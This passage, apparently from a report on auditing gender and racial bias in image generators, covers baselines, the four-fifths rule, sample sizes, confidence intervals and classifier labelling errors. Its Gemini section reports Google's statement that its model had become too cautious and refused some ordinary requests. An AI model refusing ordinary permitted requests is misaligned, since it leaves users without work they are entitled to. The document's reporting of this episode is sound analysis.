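For nurses, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is the closest of the four to parity and the furthest from the workforce, but the differences are small for samples of 100 images, so neither ranking is secure. The paper reports both distances, calling the distance from 50% the "stereotype score" and the distance from the workforce the "amplification gap". Averaged over all 20 occupations, version 1.5 has a slightly lower stereotype score than Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (28.9 against 29.1) but a larger amplification gap. Gupta and Brown call a result with 35% men among the nurses better than one with 40% to 42%, which is true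 only if the workforce is the target.

Images from earlier models also failed to match workforce shares. Naik and Nushi collected 50 images of people for each occupation from DALL-E 2 and from the first version of Stable Diffusion, and paid three people to label each image. They compared 43 occupations with 2022 labour statistics. Women's share of the images was within 5 percentage points of their share of the workforce in eight of the 43 occupations for DALL-E 2 and seven for Stable Diffusion.

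Yet the correlation between the images and the workforce was high, at 0.84 and 0.87. The models ranked jobs fairly accurately by their share of women, but got the actual shares wrong. Naik and Nushi left out some prompts, including "a truck driver", because the resulting pictures tended to show trucks without people.

Mucher and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison for race. They picked occupations in which each racial group is well represented and compared the images with US census data. Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented White figures by 20% for occupation prompts. It underrepresented Black people for every occupation, surname and place prompt where their census share was above 5%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo produced too many Asian chief executives and actors, but too few Asian nail technicians. An auditor who looked only at its overall share of Asian figures would have missed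 the shortfall among nail technicians.

### The general population

A general-population baseline makes the most sense for prompts that don't name a job. When Naik and Nushi asked for "a person", 30% of DALL-E 2's figures were women. Stable Diffusion's figures were 66% women and 28% men, with the rest unclear. The two models departed from an even split by similar amounts in opposite directions. At least 70% of the figures from each model looked White.

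This baseline is close to parity for gender, since about half of the public is female, but for race it can be far from both parity and the occupation's workforce. Zhou and colleagues give the Black share of all US workers as 12.6%, but the share among truck drivers is 20.2%. If a model's images of truck drivers matched the whole labour force, the four-fifths ratio for Black drivers, measured against real truck drivers, would be 0.57.

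The auditor must also decide which population to use as the baseline. Of the three models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo differed most from US census data, partly because it generated so many Asian figures. Mucher and colleagues observe that a global baseline would include many more Asian people and be closer to this model's output.

Zhou and colleagues generated about 8,000 portraits covering 1,016 job titles and used the whole labour force as the baseline, which creates a weighting problem. Women made up 23% of the people shown by Midjourney, 35% by Stable Diffusion and 42% by DALL-E 2, compared with 46.8% of US workers.

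Each job title has the same weight in the portraits, but in the labour force a job counts in proportion to the number of people who do it. For example, the United States has about 3.5 million registered nurses, 87.3% of them women, and about 350,000 firefighters, 5.1% of them women. Women make up 80% of the two groups combined. A model that matched the share of women in each job exactly, but drew equal numbers of nurses and firefighters, would show 46% women and appear to fall 34 points short. Zhou and colleagues also compared occupations one at a time, which avoids this problem, and found too few women and too few Black figures in most of them.

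### The training data

Comparing a model's images with its training data can show whether the model exaggerates the skew in that data, which researchers call bias amplification. They can measure it only for models with public training data, such as the early versions of Stable Diffusion, which learned from LAION, a collection of captioned web images.

The earlier figures for engineers, with 10% women in the images and 25% in the training set, come from Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. They generated 500 images for each of four prompts in each of 62 occupations, then looked for training images whose captions named the same occupation. If *G* is the percentage of women among the generated images and *T* the percentage in the training images, amplification is:

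|*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

For engineers this is 40 − 25, or 15 points. The average across occupations was 12.57 points, so the model seemed to make the skew considerably worse.

But the captions were unlike the prompts. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics in the training set but only 30% of the male ones. A neutral prompt such as "a photo of the face of a mechanic" resembles the captions that don't mention gender, and the pictures with those captions show fewer women. The researchers repeated the comparison with closer and closer matches:

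| Training images in the comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Only captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Only similar captions without gender words | 4.35 points |
| The same captions reused as prompts | 0.68 points |

By the last measure, the model reproduced its training data almost exactly. It drew male engineers because the pictures it had learned to associate with a plain mention of an engineer mostly showed men.

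Other studies have reached similar conclusions. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) also compared Stable Diffusion with LAION and found no clear tendency for the model to amplify the data's skew in specific occupations. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to label the perceived gender and race of about 200 million figures in that collection. A simple linear formula based on how often men and women appeared alongside particular words predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in the caption-matching model CLIP. Most of the skew, then, comes from the data, though a sizeable part remains unexplained.

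These findings help a developer decide what to fix, but the training data is still a poor baseline. A model that copied a badly skewed collection would get a perfect score, and a company could improve its score by making its training data as skewed as its images. An auditor who used the filtered collection as the baseline would miss the effect of OpenAI's filter for sexual and violent images, which left an earlier model producing almost only male chief executives.

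The engineers show how far the baselines can diverge for a single set of images. The workforce figure here is the 16% that *Newer Is Not Fairer* gives for engineers:

| Baseline for engineers | Women in the baseline | Ratio for images with 10% women |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.11 |
| Training images, any caption | 25% | 0.33 |
| Workforce | 16% | 0.58 |
| Training images, captions without gender words | 10% | 1.00 |

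Seshadri and colleagues say that comparisons with the training data and with the real world answer "fundamentally different questions". A score of 1.0 in the last row means that the model didn't add to the skew, but it doesn't show whether 10% is an acceptable share of women.

### Image search

Before image generators existed, someone who needed a picture of a nurse would probably have searched for one online. Comparing a generator with a search engine shows whether the generator gives people a more skewed set of pictures.

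An image-search baseline is practical because the auditor can search with the same words used in the prompt, without having to find a matching job title. The search will return pictures of florists and cheerleaders as readily as nurses, and the same classifier can label both the search results and the generated images.

Zhou and colleagues collected the first ten Google results for each of their 1,016 job titles. Women made up 44.5% of the people in these results, close to their share of the labour force and higher than their share in images from any of the three generators. Black people made up 5.4%, less than half their share of the labour force.

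The result for race therefore depends on the baseline. Black people were 9% of the figures in Midjourney's images, which is too few compared with the labour force (a ratio of 0.69) and too many compared with Google (0.58). Stable Diffusion's 5% would pass the four-fifths threshold against Google (0.92) but fall far below it against the labour force (0.37).

Search results have biases of their own. Naik and Nushi cite 2015 research that found that for an occupation with equal numbers of women and men, about 45% of the people in the results would be women. A 2020 follow-up found that women were still underrepresented, and so were people of colour. Results also change whenever the search company adjusts its ranking, and they increasingly include generated pictures. An auditor who uses search results as a baseline should save them and record the date.

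### The case for mirroring the workforce

People who favour the workforce baseline usually appeal to accuracy. A student who asks for 20 pictures of truck drivers may take them as information about who drives trucks. If half of the pictures show women, the student will overestimate how many truck drivers are women. A company that mirrors the workforce can also point to a published figure instead of defending a number of its own, and the target will change as the workforce does.

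One reply is that the workforce may itself be the result of discrimination. Suppose every trucking company hired like the one in the earlier example, which selected a quarter of its female applicants and half of its male ones. Women would be 5% of drivers, and a model that showed 5% would score a perfect 1.0, even though the hiring behind that figure would fail the four-fifths rule. Naik and Nushi similarly say that matching their own baseline, the labour statistics, wouldn't make a model fair, but would mean that it wasn't making the existing bias worse.

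The accuracy argument is also stronger for a large set of pictures than for one. A teacher who needs a single picture of a nurse for a worksheet will get either a woman or a man, and neither is inaccurate. The 87% figure applies across thousands of requests, which only the company sees. Someone also has to choose which country, year and job title the official figure should cover.

### The case for equal shares

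Supporters of parity can argue that a user who types "a nurse" has given no reason to prefer a woman or a man, so the model shouldn't favor either. Users who want one or the other can ask for it. Parity also prevents a model from repeating the results of past discrimination, and it shows children who use the model at school that people like them can do any job. Mucher and colleagues give the example of a pupil who asks for a lawyer six times and gets a White man each time. About 5% of US lawyers are Black, so a model that mirrored the profession would still give most such pupils six lawyers who weren't Black. Whether pictures influence what children think or choose is a separate, empirical question.

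There are also serious objections to parity. Images that show equal numbers of female and male truck drivers may give the impression that women no longer have trouble getting into the job. For nurses, parity would cut women's share of the images from 87% to 50%, in a profession that women built and still mostly staff. Someone could defend that as encouragement for men to become nurses, but that goal needs its own argument, and it isn't what people usually have in mind when they worry about too few women in pictures of people at work. For race, parity doesn't even set a definite target, as the category lists showed.

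In the United States, a public body that tries to impose a target also faces a legal objection. Mucher and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional", and that requiring a company to meet demographic targets in its images could amount to compelled speech. A company that chooses a target for its own product doesn't raise the same problem.

The appropriate baseline depends on how the images will be used. A careers website trying to attract applicants has good reason to use equal shares, while a publisher illustrating a textbook chapter on the labour market has good reason to use the workforce. A general-purpose model serves both, so its developer can't satisfy everyone with one target.

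Many results would count as skewed whether the baseline is equal shares or the workforce. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, at least 97% of the computer programmers drawn by each version of Stable Diffusion were men, although women are 22% of programmers in the paper's workforce figures. The images are more lopsided than the profession itself, so supporters of either baseline would want more women in them. They would disagree about results like those for nurses, where the images are more balanced than the workforce, which is an improvement if the target is equal shares but an error if the target is the workforce.

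### Gemini and the "woke AI" order

The dispute became public in February 2024, when users of Google's Gemini chatbot found that it drew people of colour as German soldiers from the Second World War, and women and people of colour as popes and founders of the United States. Within days, Google stopped the chatbot from generating pictures of people.

Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want to see a variety, it said. But Google said it had failed to allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong, and that the model had become too cautious and refused some ordinary requests.

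Google had, in effect, applied a worldwide general-population baseline to prompts that called for a historical one. The prompt "a German soldier in 1943" specifies a fairly definite reference population. The prompt "a nurse" doesn't, so the episode doesn't settle whether 50% or 87% of the nurses in generated images should be women, but it does show that no single target suits every prompt.

President Trump cited the example in a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order says an AI model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the country's founders because diversity requirements were put ahead of accuracy. It told US federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

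The order covers models that agencies buy, not those that companies sell to the public, and it defines them by their ability to answer in ordinary language. It could therefore apply to a chatbot that also draws pictures, but apparently not to a program that only generates images.

The order sets no demographic shares. Its requirement for historical accuracy would rule out Gemini's soldiers, and a supporter might extend the same reasoning to the workforce baseline, because 87% of nurses are women. But a supplier could also call a model neutral if it draws men and women equally often when the user hasn't specified a gender. An agency that wanted pictures of nurses for a recruitment leaflet would still have to tell the supplier which baseline to use.

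## How many images a verdict needs

Even after an auditor has settled on a baseline, chance can turn a pass into a fail, especially in a small sample.

### How often a balanced generator fails

Suppose a generator is exactly balanced, so each picture of "a doctor" is equally likely to show a woman or a man. An auditor generates 10 pictures and divides the smaller count by the larger. A 5–5 split gives 1.0 and is the only split that passes, because even a 4–6 split gives 0.67, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

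If a generator is equally likely to show a woman or a man in each picture, ten pictures can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences. Only the 252 sequences with five of each pass the four-fifths rule, so this unbiased generator passes 252 ÷ 1,024 = 24.6% of the time and fails about 75% of the time.

The next table repeats the calculation for larger samples. The last column is for a second generator, which shows women 40% of the time. Its long-run ratio is 0.67, so it should fail.

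| Images | Numbers of women that pass | Balanced generator fails | Generator with 40% women passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 75% | 20% |
| 20 | 9 to 11 | 50% | 35% |
| 100 | 45 to 55 | 27% | 18% |
| 500 | 223 to 277 | 1.4% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 445 to 555 | 0.04% | 0.2% |

With 20 images, the balanced generator passes half the time and the skewed one passes about a third of the time, so a pass is weak evidence that a generator is balanced. With about 300 images, the balanced generator fails roughly 5% of the time. A generator right at the limit, where women make up 44.4% of its figures in the long run, will pass about half the time however many images the auditor generates.

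The failure rate sometimes rises as images are added, because counts are whole numbers. With nine images, a 4–5 split gives exactly 0.8 and passes, so the balanced generator fails only 51% of the time. Adding a tenth image raises that to 75%. A set of five images can never pass, since its most even split, 2–3, gives a ratio of only 0.67.

A wider range reduces these false alarms. TikTok's test, which requires a bias score below 0.2, would fail a balanced generator about 6% of the time with the 100 images per prompt that its researchers used. But the test also accepts generators that show women in 41% of images.

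Testing many occupations makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor generates 100 images for each of 20 occupations, a generator that is balanced in all of them will fail about five on average and has about a 0.2% chance of passing all 20. Even with 500 images per occupation, it will fail at least one about a quarter of the time.

Studies of hiring software often omit this uncertainty too. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed fairness evaluations of hiring tools and found that 75% of the results had no estimate of variability. In their example, two situations have the same expected impact ratio of 0.85, but the ratio varies more in the second, so a result below 0.8 is over 60% more likely there.

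### Scores that can't average zero

Some studies report a score instead of a verdict, and chance inflates scores too. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated 20 images for each of 100 prompts with three models. They scored each prompt by the gap between men's and women's shares, as TikTok's bias score does for two genders. They then averaged the results and described a score of 0 as no gender bias.

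With 20 usable images per prompt, a balanced generator would score about 0.18 on average rather than 0, because a surplus of three women on one prompt and a surplus of three men on another both raise the score. The average falls to 0.08 with 100 images per prompt and 0.04 with 500. Adding more prompts doesn't lower it, since each one contributes its own chance imbalance. An auditor using this kind of score should compare it with the value expected from chance alone for the same number of images per prompt.

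### More than two groups

Chance failures are much more common when an auditor compares several skin tones or racial groups. Suppose a generator shows each of five groups equally often, and the auditor generates 10 images. The set passes only if each group appears exactly twice. Otherwise, at least one group has three or more images and another has one or none, so the ratio is at most 0.33.

The probability of two images for every group is:

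10! ÷ (2!⁵ × 5¹⁰) = 113,400 ÷ 9,765,625 = 1.2%

The generator fails the other 98.8% of the time. With 100 images, it fails about 95% of the time, because all five counts have to be within four images of each other to pass. Even with 1,000 images, it fails roughly one time in six.

### Rare groups

When the baseline is the workforce, some groups should appear only occasionally. If women are 8% of truck drivers, a generator that matches the workforce has a 0.92²⁰, or 0.19, probability of showing no women in 20 images. An auditor who got 20 men could not conclude much. It takes 36 images for the probability to drop below 5%, a conventional limit for calling a result surprising.

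*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to tests that try to make AI models produce harmful answers. If a model would give a harmful answer to 1% of prompts, a tester needs 299 prompts before the chance of seeing no harmful answers falls below 5%. An auditor would need the same number of images to be equally confident that the absence of a group that should appear 1% of the time isn't due to chance.

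Showing that a group is missing takes far fewer images than measuring its share. For a baseline of 8%, the baseline-adjusted ratio is at least 0.8 if the image share is between 6.5% and 9.8%, so the auditor has to know the share to within about 1.5 percentage points. The usual formula for the number of images is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the expected share and *d* is the margin of error. With the factor 1.96, about 95% of samples will have a share within *d* of the true share. For *p* = 0.08 and *d* = 0.015, the result is about 1,260 images.

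The next table does this for other baselines. The margin is the distance from the baseline to the lowest share that passes.

| Group's baseline share | Lowest share that passes | Images before its absence is surprising | Images to measure its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 299 | 9,660 |
| 2% | 1.6% | 149 | 4,860 |
| 8% | 6.5% | 36 | 1,260 |
| 20% | 16.7% | 14 | 550 |
| 50% | 44.4% | 5 | 310 |

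A set of 100 images of truck drivers passes against the 8% baseline if it contains seven, eight or nine women. A generator that matched the workforce exactly would fail by chance 58% of the time with 100 images, and about 3% of the time with 1,260.

### Five pictures of police officers

Published claims are sometimes based on very few images. CMOtech UK's *AI images skew UK jobs towards white, male workers* (2025) reports an analysis by Berlew, a design studio, which used one leading model to generate five images for each of 11 British occupations. Women make up 35% of UK police officers, but only one of the five officers in the images was a woman.

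If a generator matched the workforce exactly, the chance of each result would be:

- No women: 0.65⁵ = 11.6%
- One woman: 5 × 0.35 × 0.65⁴ = 31.2%
- One or none: 42.8%

A generator with no skew relative to the police workforce would produce at most one woman in five images 43% of the time. For one woman in five to be statistically significant at the 5% level, women would have to make up about 66% of police officers. If Berlew had found the same 20% in a set of 50 images, the probability of a result that low without skew would have been about 2%, which is much stronger evidence of skew.

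The article's other counts are similar. One of the five generated members of Parliament was a woman, compared with 40.5% of real members. A generator that matched Parliament would show one woman or none in five images 33% of the time. All five generated nurses were women, in a workforce that is 89% women. A generator that matched the workforce would produce this result 56% of the time, more often than any other. The article says the model overstated the share of men in every profession, but none of the five nurses was a man.

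All five nurses also looked white, although 34% of UK nurses are from ethnic minorities. A generator that matched the workforce would produce five white nurses 13% of the time, so this result is the most suggestive of the four but still not surprising.

Berlew used the first five images because it believes most people use image generators that way. That is a reasonable way to show what one user might see, but another user making the same request could easily see two or three female officers. The 11 occupations add up to 55 images, and a consistent pattern across them could be real evidence, but the article gives counts for only a few occupations.

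### What the hiring guideline does with small numbers

The federal agencies that wrote the four-fifths rule knew that it would be unreliable for small samples. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines describes an employer who hires 3 of 20 male applicants and 1 of 10 female applicants. The selection rates are 15% and 10%, so the impact ratio is 0.67. The agencies would not treat this as adverse impact without more information, because the employer hired only four people.

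The agencies also give a quick check, which is whether one different hire would reverse which group does better. If it would, they consider it inappropriate to take enforcement action on the ratio alone. For example, if an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), the ratio is 0.75. If one more of those hired had been Black and one fewer white, the rates would have been 20% for Black applicants and 18.75% for white applicants.

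This check does little to protect image generators from failing by chance. With two genders and equal shares as the target, changing one picture in a failing set can make the underrepresented gender the majority only if the set has seven images or fewer. A set of 20 with eight women fails the 0.8 test, and changing one man to a woman still leaves more men than women. The failure therefore stands, although a balanced generator produces a split at least that uneven half the time.

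When an employer's numbers are too small to be reliable, the guidelines allow the agencies to consider the selection procedure's results over a longer period or in similar circumstances elsewhere. An auditor who has too few images can generate more.

The agencies don't expect employers to calculate an impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of both the local labour force and the applicants, though employers must still keep records on it. An auditor could use the same cut-off but has less reason to, because even a 1% group can be measured with enough images.

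Small groups can easily be absent from samples of ordinary size. Across the 8,000 images in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, a classifier labelled 0.7% of the figures as Indian. At that rate, about half of all sets of 100 figures would include none labelled Indian.

### Exact tests

The agencies normally rely on the ratio alone and turn to significance tests when an employer makes a large number of selections.

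Those tests usually compare two groups' selection rates. The exact binomial test is the appropriate one for comparing a set of images with a fixed baseline. It uses the baseline share to calculate the probability of every possible count. The p-value is the sum of the probabilities of all counts that are no more likely than the one the auditor got. Because the test uses exact probabilities instead of an approximation, it works for small samples and rare groups.

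With 20 images and a 50% baseline, the p-value is 4.1% for five women and 11.5% for six. At the usual 5% level, only a set with five or fewer women (or 15 or more) differs significantly from an even split. Sets with six, seven or eight women fail the 0.8 test, but chance could easily explain them.

For the truck driver images in the earlier example, the exact test gives a p-value of 36% against a workforce share of 8%. By both this test and the *Castaneda* method, chance could explain the gap.

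A generator may still be skewed even if a test finds no significant difference. If women are 40% of a generator's figures in the long run, a test on 20 images will detect the skew only about 13% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 200 images. The EEOC says the agencies prefer a simple ratio because a significance test is likely to miss even a large real difference when few people are selected.

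### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval conveys more than a p-value because it shows which long-run shares are compatible with the sample. The exact 95% interval contains roughly the shares that an exact test would not reject. For five women in 100 images of truck drivers, it runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, so the generator's long-run share of women could be far below their 8% share of the workforce, equal to it or somewhat above it.

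The simpler method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for rare groups. If none of 20 generated truck drivers is a woman, it gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the generator never draws female truck drivers. The exact interval is 0% to 16.8%.

Other methods correct the problem by adding a few imaginary observations to the data. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of biases in language models, used one of these methods to compare pairs of rates. Even with samples of 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs, the interval included zero for 17 of the 52 biases the study had detected.

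Even a wide interval can rule out some values. *Newer Is Not Fairer* included a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, using 20 images for each of five occupations. Thirteen of the 20 nurses were women, which gives an exact interval of about 41% to 85%. This result is compatible with equal shares of women and men, but not with the workforce, where 87% of nurses are women.

### Thirteen models, 75 images each

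A study can measure an overall average precisely but provide little evidence about any one model. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, from September 2025, covers 965 images. Each model received the same 75 prompts and made one image per prompt, except that two models refused ten requests between them.

Men appeared in 61.0% of all the images. If the 965 images were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, which leaves little doubt that the average across the 13 models is above 50%. But people use individual models, and each model's share has a margin of about 11 points. With 75 images, a model that generates men and women equally often would fail the two-sided 0.8 test by chance 36% of the time.

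The models at either end of the ranking seem to differ. Runway's Gen-4 showed men in 46.7% of its images (interval roughly 35% to 59%), and Recraft V3 showed them in 73.3% (roughly 62% to 83%). The order in between is much less certain. The seven models that showed men most often differ by at most five images, so a second run could easily rearrange them.

The study also divides the professions into three groups of 25, which increases each model's margin of error to about 20 points. For stereotypically female professions, one model showed men in 7 of 25 images, which is significantly different from 50% (p = 0.043). Another model showed men in one more image, 8 of 25, and its result isn't significantly different from 50% (p = 0.108).

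Amazon's Nova Canvas received the highest fairness score, and the paper reports no significant difference between its results for stereotypically male and female professions. The model showed men in 16 of 25 images of the stereotypically male professions and 9 of 24 images of the stereotypically female ones. The gap is 26.5 points, with a 95% interval from about zero to more than 50. These 49 images aren't enough to tell whether the model is nearly free of stereotypes or strongly affected by them.

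Refusals reduce the sample further. Amazon's Titan refused nine of the 25 prompts for stereotypically male professions. Men appeared in 12 of the remaining 16 images, but in a sample that small, 75% isn't significantly different from 50%.

### When a trivial gap becomes significant

Large samples create the opposite problem, because an auditor can easily generate enough images to make almost any gap statistically significant. Gupta and Brown generated the 8,000 images for *Newer Is Not Fairer* on a consumer graphics card. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) started with more than 3 million images and kept about 2.29 million that they could use.

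With 2.29 million independent images, the margin of error around an even split is less than 0.07 percentage points. If 49.9% of a generator's images showed women, the difference from parity would therefore be statistically significant, though users could not notice it and few people would consider it important.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* contains a less extreme example. Men appeared in 77% of 2,000 Stable Diffusion 1.5 images and 81% of 2,000 SDXL images. The p-value is 0.2%, but Cramér's V, the paper's measure of effect size, is only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 images per model, the same percentages would have given a p-value of about 50%.

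The hiring guidelines deal with this by calling for practical as well as statistical significance. The EEOC gives the example of an employer who rejects anyone with an arrest record, which would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. That leaves 90% and 96% eligible, a ratio of 0.94, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the figures come from a large national sample and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

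An auditor can separate the two questions by comparing the confidence interval with a range of acceptable shares fixed in advance. The generator passes if the interval lies entirely inside the range and fails if it lies entirely outside. If the interval crosses a limit, the auditor needs more images. The table uses the range implied by the two-sided 0.8 test, 44.4% to 55.6%.

| Women | Images | 95% interval | Significantly different from 50%? | Verdict |
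|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 19% to 64% | No | Undecided |
| 40 | 100 | 30% to 50.3% | No | Undecided |
| 400 | 1,000 | 37% to 43% | Yes | Fail |
| 49,000 | 100,000 | 48.7% to 49.3% | Yes | Pass |

In the first three rows, women are 40% of the figures, and only the number of images changes. In the last row, the gap is statistically significant but far too small to matter under this range. This kind of verdict requires more images than the simple ratio. With 1,000 images, a balanced generator would pass about 88% of the time, and most of the other results would be undecided.

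### Images that resemble each other

All these calculations assume that each image is an independent draw. For a single prompt, that is usually reasonable if the auditor uses a new random seed for each image. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes such a procedure, fixing one prompt and drawing the starting noise independently for every image.

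The assumption fails when the auditor generalizes from a few prompts to all images of nurses. "A headshot of a nurse" might produce 80% women and "a person working as a nurse" 50%. Two images from the same wording are then more alike than two from different wordings. Generating another 1,000 headshots would measure the 80% very precisely but add no information about other wordings a user might choose.

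Statisticians account for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of images in each cluster (for example, all the images from one wording), and ρ (rho) is the correlation between images in the same cluster. Dividing the total number of images by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent images that would be equally informative.

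*Newer Is Not Fairer* used 100 images for each combination of occupation and model, 20 from each of five wordings. It gives a margin of error of 9.8 points, calculated as if the images were independent. The next table shows what the margin would be if images from the same wording were correlated.

| Correlation (ρ) | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 9.8 points |
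| 0.05 | 1.95 | 51 | 14 points |
| 0.171 | 4.25 | 24 | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 10 | 32 points |

The value 0.171 comes from text rather than images. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), which studied how readily Google's Gemini models flatter or agree with users, measured this correlation between responses to the same prompt, using 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The design effect was 5.15, so the responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and the published margins of error should have been about 2.3 times as wide. The main findings held after this correction because the differences were large.

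Images from one prompt also tend to resemble each other. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an image model to draw 4,705 scenes and kept those whose pictures leaned towards a known stereotype. They then redrew 300 kept scenes and 300 rejected ones with new seeds. The new pictures leaned towards the stereotype in 61.2% of the kept scenes and 8.7% of the rejected ones, so the first pictures of a scene helped predict the later ones.

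The 13-model study used each prompt only once per model, but all 13 models received the same prompts, so its pooled images form clusters of up to 13. If ρ were 0.171 there too, the 965 images would be equivalent to about 320 independent ones. The margin of error around the 61.0% average would then be about 5 points instead of 3, which would still leave the average clearly above 50%.

Some systems may produce stronger correlations. Suppose a chatbot adds one randomly chosen demographic description to a user's request and then makes four images from it. If the description fixes the figure's gender, all four images show the same gender, ρ is 1, and 100 images provide as much information as 25 independent ones. A chatbot that always drew two women and two men in each batch would have the opposite effect, because the share of women would never vary.

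Researchers can also allow for clusters without estimating ρ. They draw whole clusters at random, with replacement, thousands of times, recalculate the result each time and measure how much it varies. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) did this with repeated edits of the same photographs, and warns that treating the repeats as independent would give intervals that are too narrow. *HoloFair* (2026), a fairness benchmark for image generators, resamples both the prompts and the images.

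Resampling works poorly with five wordings, because five clusters are too few to estimate how much wordings differ. An auditor generating 100 images would do better to write 20 wordings and generate five images from each. With a correlation of 0.171 between images from the same wording, those 100 images would be equivalent to 59 independent ones, compared with 24 if they came from five wordings with 20 images each.

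## Errors from labels, prompts and pooling

A larger sample reduces chance error but not labelling error. If a classifier labels 3% of men as women, it will do so whether the set has a hundred images or a million.

An employer can ask job applicants to state their own sex and race. Girrbach and colleagues, in their study of everyday prompts, call self-reporting good practice for pictures of real people, but consider it more acceptable to assign a perceived gender to a generated figure because there is no real person to misidentify. There is also nobody to confirm the label, so 97% accuracy on generated images usually means that the classifier agreed with a human rater on 97% of them.

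### Who labels the figures

Human raters agree about gender much more often than about race. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026), a study of a method for balancing generated images, had two people label the same pictures independently. They agreed on gender 99% to 100% of the time, but on race, which had five categories, only about 80% of the time. The language model GPT-4o matched one rater's race labels about 95% of the time and the other's 83% to 86% of the time, so its accuracy depends on which rater the researchers treat as correct.

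Girrbach and colleagues had two people check 648 photographs for their work on the LAION collection. The raters tended to confuse the same racial groups that the classifier confused. Other studies rely on a single rater. In *Unveiling Bias*, by Cordero, Zhao and colleagues, one researcher labelled all 2,800 images from DALL-E 3, so there is no way to tell how often a second rater would have disagreed.

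Most large audits use software to label the people in images. Face classifiers such as FairFace and DeepFace find a face and sort it into fixed categories. Vision-language models such as BLIP-2 can process the whole picture, so in an audit of occupations, a toolbox or a stethoscope might influence the label. Girrbach and colleagues reduced that risk in their study of everyday prompts by isolating each person from the rest of the picture before using a model to label gender.

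Runway's researchers checked BLIP-2 against their own labels for 750 images. It matched their gender labels in 99.9% of the images but their skin tone labels in only 63.4%, although there were just three skin tones to choose from. Two more recent studies each tested several programs. *BiasIG* (2026) used 1,000 generated images labelled by ten trained annotators. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used prompts that named a group, such as "a group of three Black women", and treated the requested group as the correct label for each of 1,832 faces.

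| Study | Software | Gender | Race or skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esposito and colleagues (Runway) | BLIP-2 | 99.9% | 63.4% |
| *BiasIG* | BLIP-2 | 97.4% | 77.1% |
| *BiasIG* | CLIP | 87.2% | 71.4% |
| *BiasIG* | InternVL | 100% | 74.3% |
| *BiasIG* | InternVL, after training on 195,000 more faces | 100% | 98.6% |
| Gaintseva and colleagues | CLIP | 97% to 100% | 48% to 55% |
| *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering* | CLIP | Over 99% | 95% to 96% |
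| *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering* | DeepFace | 93% | 88% |

CLIP's accuracy at classifying race ranges from about 50% to 96%. Differences in the test images probably explain much of this range. A model asked for a Black woman tends to draw someone most people would label that way, but a neutral prompt can produce a face that even human raters disagree about.

An average can also hide very poor results for one group. Gaintseva and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels as the standard and found that CLIP labelled as white only 26% of the white figures drawn by SDXL, and 5% of those drawn by another generator, SANA-1.5. It often labelled the others Latino or Asian. Most of SDXL's figures were white, so CLIP's mistakes made SDXL look more balanced than it was. The average distance from equal racial shares was 0.145 with CLIP's labels and 0.243 with GPT-4o's.

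The way an auditor crops an image can also affect a model's accuracy. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested the model LLaVA on photographs of real faces. When the crop included more of the background, its accuracy fell from 80% to 62% for white faces and rose from 24% to 52% for Latino faces.

### Pictures without one clear face

Some images have no usable label. Lyu and colleagues had people label 6,000 generated images, and the raters couldn't assign a gender to about 12% of them. These images showed several people, nobody, or someone whose face wasn't visible.

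CLIP on its own gives every picture a label, even one of an empty room. An earlier study tried to fix this by keeping only labels with high confidence scores. Lyu and colleagues found that this method discarded 81% of the clear pictures and overstated one generator's bias score by 27%. They got much better results by first removing pictures with no detectable face or more than one prominent person. This filter removed 83% of the unusable pictures and kept 98% of the clear ones.

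The number of unusable pictures varies by occupation. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, most of the astronauts wore helmets that hid their faces, so the researchers could use only 93 of the 200 pictures. One model, Stable Cascade, produced pictures of buildings for the prompt "an architect".

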